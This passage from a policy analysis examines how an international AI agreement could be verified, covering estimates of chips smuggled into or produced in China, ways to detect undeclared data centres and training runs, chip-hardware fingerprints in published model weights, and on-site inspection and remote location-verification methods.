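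The other method starts from the market inside China, where it is legal to sell these chips. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, and Epoch AI assumes that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. At middling values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, the market would handle 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI adds more for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

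Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion cases. It concludes with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent. But both methods rely on press investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

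Earlier estimates were lower but also had wide ranges. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly small and predicted it would grow. Two of its researchers, Grunewald and Fist, later estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips in 2024 (range 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because of newer evidence that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Epoch AI also borrowed ranges from CNAS for its market method, so the broad agreement among the three is weaker support than it appears.

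These totals exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies rent, which belong in another country's declaration. A Chinese declaration that listed only legal imports and domestic chips might leave out a third of the country's computing power, and officials in Beijing might not know the true figure either.

### Chips made in China

Outside estimates of how many chips Chinese factories produce differ widely. Huawei, the leading maker, is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish unit sales of its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI had to choose among other people's estimates for 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000 and SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000 chips, or about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It suspects that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, which would explain part of the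 gap.

The highest and lowest figures differ by about 600,000 chips, or roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 50 times what a violator would need to exceed a training ceiling of 10^26 FLOP within a year.

Public accounts make these estimates much more accurate. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese maker listed in Shanghai, disclosed in its annual report that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Analysts still had to subtract an estimated 7,200 small chips for other devices, but the remaining error is a few thousand chips instead of several hundred thousand.

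Huawei's stockpiles also make counting parts less reliable. Engineers who took apart its 910C, the best Ascend chip of 2025, found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Epoch AI. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts during 2024 and 2025. An inspector who knew exactly how many dies Chinese factories made in 2025 would still have underestimated Huawei's output for that year.

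For 2026 Epoch AI worked from the memory each chip needs:

| Memory used in Huawei's 2026 chips | Estimated chips |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, slower than HBM | 750,000 |
| Leftover Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese-made HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

These add up to 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. An inspector who counted only Chinese-made HBM would account for 240,000 of them. Counting HBM from every source would still miss half, because Huawei designed its cheaper 950PR chip to work without HBM.

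Like Epoch AI, The Wall Street Journal's sources expected a total of about 1.5 million chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The two figures may agree partly because they share inputs. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 750,000 950PR chips, a production target according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, so actual output could fall short.

Figures for SMIC, the company that makes most of the dies for Huawei's newer chips, don't narrow the range much. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Wall Street Journal put the 2025 figure for all of China at about 30,000 a month and reported plans for more than 500,000 by 2030. The sources may define "advanced" differently. SemiAnalysis also thinks that Ascend production needs at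 most 20,000 wafers a month, so SMIC has room to make many more dies than Huawei currently uses.

SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC, but outsiders have to guess the exact share that work. Huawei is adding two factories of its own, and Tom's Hardware describes their ownership as unclear. An inspecting party would have to establish which factories' records it needs before it could check them.

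### When the estimate and the declaration differ

Suppose a country declares 1.7 million H100-equivalents, but outsiders estimate that it has 2.0 million, with a standard error of 300,000. The standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. If errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of estimates fall within one standard error of the truth.

The gap is exactly one standard error. If the country is honest, outsiders would still overestimate its stock by at least this much 16% of the time. If it is hiding 300,000 chips, 2.0 million is the most likely estimate, but it is only about 1.6 times as likely as it would be if the declaration were honest. An analyst who previously put the chance that the country was hiding this many at 10% should now put it at about 15%. That increase justifies asking the country questions, but it is too small to support an accusation.

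The inspecting party could decide to demand an explanation only when the gap reaches two standard errors, or 600,000 chips. It would then wrongly challenge an honest country about 2% of the time. But it would challenge a country that hides 300,000 chips only 16% of the time, and one that hides 600,000 half the time. A 90% chance of catching a country that hides 300,000, with the same 2% rate of false alarms, would require reducing the standard error to about 90,000.

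A standard error of 300,000 is probably too low for China at present. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips add to that total, and Epoch AI's range for them alone corresponds to a standard error of about 400,000.

To improve the estimate, outsiders should begin with the largest source of error, because independent errors combine as squares:

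total error² = smuggling error² + domestic production error² + failure error²

For instance, errors of 250,000 for smuggling, 150,000 for domestic production and 70,000 for failed chips combine to about 300,000. If inspectors learned domestic production exactly, the total error would fall only to 260,000. If they halved the smuggling error instead, it would fall to about 210,000. To reach 90,000 they would have to cut all three by roughly 70%.

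For chips from Nvidia and other foreign makers, the most useful step would be to get unit counts and serial numbers from the makers. Inspectors would no longer have to infer sales from revenue or stocks from the dollar value of inventories, both of which Epoch AI lists among the main sources of error in its production estimates. Server makers and distributors could add the next buyer for each serial number. Any number that nobody declared would go on a list of missing chips, and one declared twice would suggest a copied label. If every country took part, the list would show how many registered chips were missing worldwide, but not where they were. Certificates of destruction would account for most of the failed chips, and chips that report their own location could make new ones easier to track.

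Smuggled chips already in China are harder to trace, since the last reliable record may be a sale to a front company in another country. Their current owners are most likely to know where they are, and an amnesty might persuade some of them to register the chips.

To check declarations of Huawei's chips, outsiders would need records from SMIC, the packaging plants and the Chinese memory makers, and a count of the foreign parts still in Huawei's warehouses. The United States could legally require Nvidia to hand over comparable records, but it would need Beijing's consent to get the records for Huawei's chips. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for Nvidia's and TSMC's records in return, and getting TSMC's would also require Taiwan's agreement.

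## Finding undeclared data centres and training runs

Sales records can show that 60,000 chips are missing, but not which building they are in. To find them without the owner's help, a government needs intelligence. Some of it comes from national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another state without its permission, such as satellites and signals interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly to include whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records. These sources rarely count chips directly. They detect side effects of owning them, such as heat, payments and staff who know the secret, and several of these are weaker at small sites.

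### How small a site can be

Colossus, the data centre that the AI company xAI built in Memphis, has about 200,000 chips and draws about 300 megawatts. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking. At the same rate, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts in total, and the owner can divide them:

| Number of sites | Chips at each | Power at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 150 MW |
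| 5 | 20,000 | 30 MW |
| 20 | 5,000 | 7.5 MW |
| 50 | 2,000 | 3 MW |

A 150-megawatt site uses as much electricity as about 140,000 American homes, and a 3-megawatt site as much as about 2,700.

Under a strict rule, a violator could carry out a banned training run at a single site too small to stand out. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts. That run used roughly three times the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. Exceeding a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP within a year would take about 8,000 H100s, which would still draw only about 12 megawatts. A violator would need a site large enough to stand out only if it were in a hurry, and even then it might avoid building one by spreading the work across smaller sites.

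Inference is easy to spread across sites, but training normally needs fast links because the chips exchange data after every small step. Large companies already train models across their own data centres over private links, and Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model this way. Slow links require a different method, such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. A version called Streaming DiLoCo sends the changes in pieces while training continues, which cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of about 100. Its developers tested it on fairly small models. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398* that they named scaling the method to larger models and more sites as the critical next step.

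In March 2026 a group took part of that step by publishing Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that it trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, the training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is half of MIRI's limit but about a two-hundredth of 10^26. A state with 50 sites would have advantages over such a group, including identical chips and dedicated cables. Each site would also have enough memory for a full copy of a very large model, since 2,000 H100s hold 160 terabytes. Training a frontier model across dozens of small sites therefore looks feasible, but no developer has publicly shown it.

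Dividing the chips among many sites also gives inspectors more places to find. If each of 50 sites has a 5% chance of discovery and the chances are independent, inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance is 39%. A violator gains by dividing the chips only if each small site is much harder to find than a single large one.

### Satellite images and Epoch AI's map

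Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across. They can't see chips through a roof, but AI data centres give off so much heat that their cooling equipment extends outside, usually onto the roof or around the building, as TechSpot explains. Analysts can count and measure this equipment to estimate a site's power. Infrared images show the heat itself. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a 150-megawatt site has to get rid of almost 150 megawatts of it. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

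The best public test of these methods is a database that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. Its researchers find candidate sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then study images, building permits and company statements, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. They use models to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. The database began with 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By May 2026 it had 38 sites worldwide, five of them without precise coordinates. Scher and Thiergart counted about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, though most of those did ordinary computing.

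The largest sites are easy to follow because they are big and take a long time to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes a database that concentrates on gigawatt-scale sites, which take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Satellites can photograph such a site many times before any of its chips are switched on, but installing chips in an existing building gives no such warning.

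American companies also help the analysts, mostly without meaning to, by applying for permits and publicizing their chips. At Colossus 2, xAI's second site near Memphis, Epoch AI's researchers could see gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, but they took the figure of 110,000 working GB200 chips from statements by Elon Musk, who runs xAI. The database therefore shows that outsiders can follow large projects whose owners work in the open, but not whether they could find a 3-megawatt site whose owner wants to hide it.

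Careful analysts disagree even about open projects. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, whereas SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. Inspectors could not easily settle this disagreement by repeating either analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the satellite images, and that SemiAnalysis sells its model privately.

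Estimates of computing power are less certain than estimates of electrical power. Few owners disclose their chips, so most figures in the database come from a site's peak power and the efficiency of the chips its owner most likely uses, as *Largest AI Data Center* explains. Even if analysts correctly measure a site at 300 megawatts, its computing power could vary nearly threefold depending on which chips it holds. It has 200,000 H100-equivalents if it holds H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, 375,000 if it holds Blackwells that each draw 2 kilowatts and count as 2.5 H100s, and about 130,000 if it holds Huawei Ascends that each draw 1.5 kilowatts and count as two-thirds of an H100.

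This uncertainty is probably greatest in China, where one campus might hold Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or both. Outsiders can study known Chinese sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a 6 November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and what it reveals about China's compute gap. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* covers others, including a large Alibaba facility that opened near Zhangjiakou, north-west of Beijing, in 2016. But satellite images of a known campus would not show that one hall contained undeclared chips.

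An owner can hide a data centre from satellites by concealing the building or its heat, or by choosing a site that already produces heat for another reason. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods. I would expect analysts to notice a new, undisguised data centre of 150 megawatts or more, but they would probably need a tip about where to look to find one of 3 megawatts.

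### Electricity

Hiding a data centre's building is easier than avoiding its power use. An analyst who can measure the energy reaching a data centre can roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform. The measurements might come from meters the owner has agreed to, or from grid records an intelligence agency has stolen.

National electricity totals are useless for finding an undeclared data centre. Epoch AI (2025) puts 30 gigawatts at about 2.5% of China's average electricity load, which implies a total of 1,200 gigawatts. A 150-megawatt site would add 0.0125% to that, far less than the variation caused by weather. An analyst would need figures for a single substation or customer, and would then have to rule out other explanations, such as an aluminium smelter, which runs day and night as a large data centre usually does.

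Records from one substation could reveal a new 150-megawatt load, and perhaps a 30-megawatt one, but a 3-megawatt load could be a factory or a hospital. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. They also list ways to evade this method, such as masking a data centre's consumption or building the data centre at a power plant, where its electricity might never cross the public grid.

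### Tenders, customs records and payments

Before a data centre uses any power, its builders have to order chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and public bodies often publish what they order. In November 2026 Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company documents. It found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) that depended on Nvidia technology, according to Fakti. If all that money were spent on Blackwell chips at $70,000 each, it would buy about 46,000. The real number could be lower, because the projects also include buildings, and a plan to buy chips does not prove they were installed.

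Job advertisements are another public source of evidence. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) cites an advertisement in which the developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, boasts that it trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Such advertisements show which chips a company works with but not how many it has. Tenders and advertisements can reveal small purchases as well as large ones, but only while the buyer sees no harm in publishing them. A covert project would publish neither, and officials may publish less once they know that foreigners read the documents.

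Analysts can search customs records for imports of chips and components that exceed what the declared sites in a region could use. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that trade figures were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips through Malaysia to China between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Such figures can indicate a route and a period, but not a specific building. They also miss chips made inside the country and chips that arrived before monitoring began, and smugglers can falsify shipment descriptions.

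Banks might notice payments for AI chips. At $70,000 a chip, 2,000 Blackwells cost $140 million, so even a small site involves a large transaction. Governments could require banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware, then compare the flags with customs data. Buyers can avoid this by splitting payments among shell companies. Covert state projects are harder to detect because they may pay through the state's own banks, which would not report the payments to a rival government.

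### Intercepted messages and people who know

Intercepts and human sources can reveal a site regardless of how much power it uses, so a 3-megawatt site with careless staff could be easier to find than a 150-megawatt site with disciplined ones. Intelligence agencies can listen to calls, read messages or break into computer networks, and they may learn the purpose of a training run as well as its location. Chips are sometimes exposed on a network, as Nvidia B300s were on that of China Telecom, a state-owned operator, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. Encryption, isolated networks and strict limits on what staff discuss make interception much harder. But training across 50 sites requires regular traffic between them, and an agency that can't read the data might still notice the pattern.

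Governments seldom explain how they learned something, so their claims are hard for others to judge. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand. He cited American intelligence (Fernholz, *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*) but published no technical evidence. An international inspectorate could hardly accuse China on that basis alone. Publishing the evidence might have exposed an informant or let Moonshot work out which channel to close.

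A recruited insider works secretly for a foreign agency, while a whistleblower decides to report a violation, perhaps to a regulator or an international body. Either could know facts that satellites cannot show, such as which hall holds the undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could in principle verify compliance alone. They say whistleblower programmes could start soon because they need no new technology, but they consider it unclear how effective any of the three would be. The effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends on whether those people can lie undetected.

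The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people take part. If each participant has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it, and they decide independently, a project with 200 participants has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 has a 10% chance. Real projects are probably less likely to be exposed than this calculation suggests, because managers choose loyal people and tell each worker as little as possible. Spreading chips across many sites usually means telling more people about the project, or at least giving more people a reason to wonder what a building is for.

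Paying and protecting informants could make them more likely to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In a case against the bank Merrill Lynch, three people shared $83 million. An AI agreement between states might not produce fines to share, so its members would have to set up a fund for rewards. They would also have to offer asylum to informants and their families. A government could also block staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews, so that every employee has a chance to talk.

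Where companies report to their own government, existing law already gives whistleblowers some protection. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the act. But SB 53 does not require a count of chips, so an employee who reported an undeclared cluster might not qualify. Whistleblowing would also reveal more in the United States than in China. More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed July's letter on pacing AI, and someone at an American company could also go to the press or Congress. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners could be prosecuted for espionage. Washington would therefore have to rely more on recruited agents, while Beijing could learn a good deal from American press reports.

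### Traces in published weights

A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips used to train it. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a non-profit research group, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which analysed only publicly released model weights. Developers often don't disclose which chips they used. Hugging Face's 2026 audit, *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, found that Zhipu was the only notable developer whose training documents recorded using Huawei's Ascend chips.

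Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values. These are generated from a number called the seed, and the same seed and settings always produce the same values. PyTorch, the most common software for this, divides the job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units, its B200 and B300 have 148, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152, so each group arranges the values differently.

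Training changes most of a model's starting weights but leaves a few intact, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving weights, then tested each match on weights he had kept out of the search. With that many attempts, he expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of distance from chance. The strongest results for the six models he flagged ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma.

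He confirmed two cases on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an H100 reproduced the surviving values of the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3.

DePue also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That is good evidence, but a method that is wrong 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in 20. Because these developers had disclosed their hardware, the test is also weak evidence of how well the method would work on a developer who tries to hide it.

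| Developer | Model (2026) | Matching Nvidia chips | Estimated number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash (April) | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro (April) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax | M3 (June) | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July) | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash (October) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
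| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro (November) | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate |

Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3 and may be a further-trained version of it, so the table may describe only five large runs. Earlier models from all four companies matched Hopper chips, as did the newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun.

The chip numbers are much weaker evidence than the matches. DePue estimated each model's training compute from its size and training data, then assumed that chips ran at 35% of peak for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But his full range for V4-Flash is 250 to 4,500, and The Vanguard reports that he and his colleagues are not confident in these figures. Fakti gives about 4,500 for Kimi K3, well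 above the best estimate in DePue's table. If DePue's estimate is roughly right, Kimi K3's final run needed only 4 to 6 megawatts at 2 kilowatts a chip, so a leading Chinese developer could have trained it in a building far too small to appear on Epoch AI's map.

The traces identify the chips that created the starting values. A developer could create those values on one machine and train on another, though it would have little obvious reason to. AMD's MI300X can also produce the same layouts if half its processing units are switched off. DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash, where 363 of the 377 values that differ between the two makers matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers it very unlikely for the other five models. The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so the companies may have rented them abroad. A Blackwell trace in a Chinese model would contradict a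 declaration only if the declaration covered rented chips or the model's training hardware.

The method works only on models whose weights are public, and a covert project has no need to publish them. A developer that publishes may also remove the trace. DePue found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although that alone does not show deliberate removal. Early in 2026 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek would probably scrub technical signs of American chips from its next model, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Now that DePue has described the method, other developers can avoid leaving the trace. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* adds that the trace depends on the developer's software as well as the chip.

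Outside checks were still incomplete in mid-November. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked the results, but he does not name them, and both companies compete with the developers he flagged. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, the public code lacked data for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. The Vanguard found no comment from the four Chinese companies.

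### Combining the evidence

Several weak sources of intelligence can add up to a fairly strong one. Suppose that within a year satellites have a 30% chance of revealing a covert site, insiders 30% and financial records 20%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39%, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 61%.

The three sources are often not independent, because an owner who is careful to hide from one tends to be careful to hide from the others. Suppose half of all violators are careless, and the sources detect them with chances of 50%, 50% and 35%. The other half are careful, and the sources detect them with chances of 10%, 10% and 5%. The averages are still 30%, 30% and 20%, but the combined chance of detection falls to 53%. For a careful violator it is only 23%, and a state that breaks an agreement this important would presumably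 be careful.

Sources can also help one another. Analysts can use an insider's tip to choose which building to photograph, and an agency can use a suspicious photograph to decide whom to recruit. This raises the chance of finding a site, but a photograph taken because of a tip is not fully independent support for it. False alarms also accumulate across sources. If each of three sources wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, together they flag about 14%. Among 500 data centres, that would be about 70 sites to investigate.

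The case of DeepSeek shows how hard it can be to tell whether sources are independent. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the company was using several thousand Blackwell chips. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the report relied on six people with knowledge of the matter, who described dealers taking apart servers in South-East Asian data centres and rebuilding them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this. The official who later spoke to Reuters said the chips were in Inner Mongolia, but may have relied on the same informants or on the article itself.

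DePue's evidence comes from the model files alone, so it independently supports the claim that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It came seven months after DeepSeek released the models, and it does not confirm where the chips were or that they were smuggled. The dealers reportedly preferred small servers with eight chips, which fits the B200 or B300 trace in V4-Flash. But V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which fits the smuggling account poorly because Nvidia sells those chips mainly in racks of 72. DeepSeek may have obtained them by another route or rented them outside China.

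## Inspecting sites and confirming where chips are

Evidence from satellites, informants or model files can lead inspectors to a building, but someone usually has to go inside to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. They could start as soon as governments let them in. They can also verify each chip's rough location over a network. This requires no visit, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. With either method, inspectors have to locate the chips once and then keep track of them.

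### The first count

The owner first gives the inspectors a list of every chip's type, serial number and exact position. It has to hand over the final list before it learns which chips they will check, and it can't move any chips until they finish. Otherwise it could replace missing chips with chips from another site. Inspectors with several sites to cover should visit them on the same day, or seal each one before they go to the next.

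At one chip a minute, ten inspectors would need about 21 eight-hour days to read 100,000 serial numbers. A random sample is much faster. If 1% of the 100,000 listed chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is present. The chance that 300 checks find at least one gap is therefore:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The sample has to grow quickly if inspectors want to detect smaller gaps:

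| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

The rule being enforced determines how small a number of missing chips inspectors need to be able to detect. If a country lists 2 million H100s and 8,000 of them are missing, the missing chips are enough to break a training ceiling of 10^26 FLOP within a year. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip by checking about 750 of the listed chips at random. If only 16 were missing, the number at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require registration, they would need to check about 340,000 for the same chance.

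These figures assume that inspectors choose each chip separately. An owner would probably remove whole racks, so a sample taken from a few racks is much less likely to reveal missing chips. If 1% of a site's racks are missing and inspectors save time by checking four racks of 72 chips, they check 288 chips but have only about a 4% chance of finding a gap.

Honest owners will also have chips missing from their sites, because chips break and are sent away for repair. If 0.5% of the listed chips are at a repair shop, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The owner should therefore list absent chips before the inspectors draw their sample, and the inspectors should check some of those chips at the repair shop.

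Finding every chip on a company's list doesn't show whether the company has others. If it lists 100,000 chips and keeps another 20,000 in a warehouse, inspectors could check every serial number and find no gaps. They can partly correct for this by also picking racks as they walk through the building and looking for them on the list. This would probably expose several thousand unlisted chips in the same halls, as long as the inspectors can open every door, but it wouldn't expose the chips in the warehouse.

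### Testing the chips

Smugglers have fooled inspectors with copied serial-number labels, so inspectors need to identify the chip itself. Many recent AI chips contain a private key, a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. The inspector sends the chip a new random number to sign, so the owner can't reuse an old signature.

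Nvidia's newer chips can also sign a record of their firmware and settings. Nvidia compares this record with the expected values and reports a pass or fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its software unaltered, but inspectors from another country would have to trust Nvidia's keys and reference values.

Inspectors can confirm that a chip works at full speed by timing it on a calculation with a known answer. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 10^17 operations in about four minutes, and a chip at half that speed takes about eight. They should disconnect the server from the network first, since another machine could otherwise do the calculation. This test would catch an owner who left broken chips in the racks and took the good ones elsewhere.

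### Seals, cameras and records

To avoid repeating the first count at every visit, inspectors can close each rack with a numbered seal that breaks when someone opens the rack. If the seal is intact and has the right number, they can assume that the contents haven't changed.

Seals work best when the chips are switched off, as in a full shutdown. In a working data centre, technicians have to open racks to replace faulty parts. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site need replacing each year, that is about 14 replacements a day, and an inspector would have to live nearby to attend them all.

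Cameras suit a busy site better. Cameras that cover only the exits and loading bays reveal little about how the owner has arranged its equipment. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms and is hard to carry past a camera unnoticed. A single chip can fit in a rucksack, so the exits may also need bag checks. Inspectors must control the cameras and sign the footage electronically, or the owner could replace it with an old recording.

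The site also keeps a record of every chip that enters or leaves. If it sends 1,500 chips to another site, inspectors can look for the chips' serial numbers in the receiving site's records and compare the dates with the camera footage. MIRI's draft treaty requires 14 days' notice for moving chips, which would give inspectors time to watch the transfer.

The interval between checks determines how much computing a violator can do before anyone notices. In a month, 8,000 missing H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations. That is a twelfth of a 10^26 ceiling, so monthly checks would be frequent enough to enforce that ceiling. But it is eight times the amount at which MIRI would ban training, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring to enforce MIRI's limit.

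### Visiting undeclared sites

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that the other side has not declared. It is the most direct way to follow up a suspicious photograph or an informant's tip. It is also the main way to deal with the warehouse in the example above, although inspectors still have to know which warehouse to visit.

The notice has to be short because chips are easy to move. A covert site with 2,000 chips has about 250 eight-chip servers, which would fit in a few lorries. Removing 3 megawatts of cooling equipment and transformers would be much harder. An empty hall with that much cooling would be suspicious, but it wouldn't prove how many chips had been there. Inspectors should therefore start watching the exits when they request access, not when they arrive.

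Governments have good reasons to object to such visits. A rival could use them to see inside an intelligence agency's data centre or a military command post. Companies would worry about visitors seeing custom chips, network designs or the names of customers. A state that is cheating can raise the same objections, so a refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose honest governments refuse 30% of requests to visit military sites and cheating ones refuse 90%. If analysts thought there was a 10% chance that a site held undeclared chips, a refusal should raise their estimate to 25%.

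The parties could limit how many requests each makes in a year, or send inspectors from a third country. They could also let the host cover sensitive equipment, since inspectors only need to know how many AI chips, if any, the building contains. But this weakens the inspection. If the host covers 100 racks, five of which contain undeclared AI chips, and lets the inspectors open ten at random, the inspectors have a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five.

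Scher and Thiergart accept that access on this scale may be politically difficult. They think it is easier when fewer countries have many chips, because fewer governments have to agree. They mention export controls as one way to keep chips concentrated, but China is unlikely to see controls on its own purchases as a contribution to an agreement.

### Plan A's licensed sites

Plan A would move AI chips into licensed sites, which American auditors could enter in China and Chinese auditors could enter in the United States. This would reduce the need for surprise visits.

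If all large groups of AI chips have to be in licensed sites, a group found anywhere else is a violation, and inspectors don't have to establish what it was computing. With fewer sites to watch, each side could also station auditors at them permanently. Most of the largest data centres could probably get a licence where they are, so mainly the owners of smaller sites would have to move.

Owners could divert chips during the move, so inspectors would have to count them before departure and again on arrival. An owner who had never declared its chips could leave them where they were. Auditors from a rival state would have more opportunity to learn secrets than visitors on a single inspection, because they would spend much longer inside. Companies could keep model weights and customer data encrypted and let auditors see only the racks and exits, but then the auditors would learn little about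 how the owner used the chips.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A remote check could confirm the location of some chips without letting a rival into the building. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rejects relying on GPS alone. GPS signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. Someone can also disguise a location inferred from an internet address by sending the traffic through another computer.

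IAPS prefers to measure how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server records how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Since the signal travels both ways, the greatest possible distance is:

distance = half the reply time × signal speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signed reply arrives within 1 millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. A radio link could be faster, but no faster than light in a vacuum, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so 150 kilometres is the safer limit.

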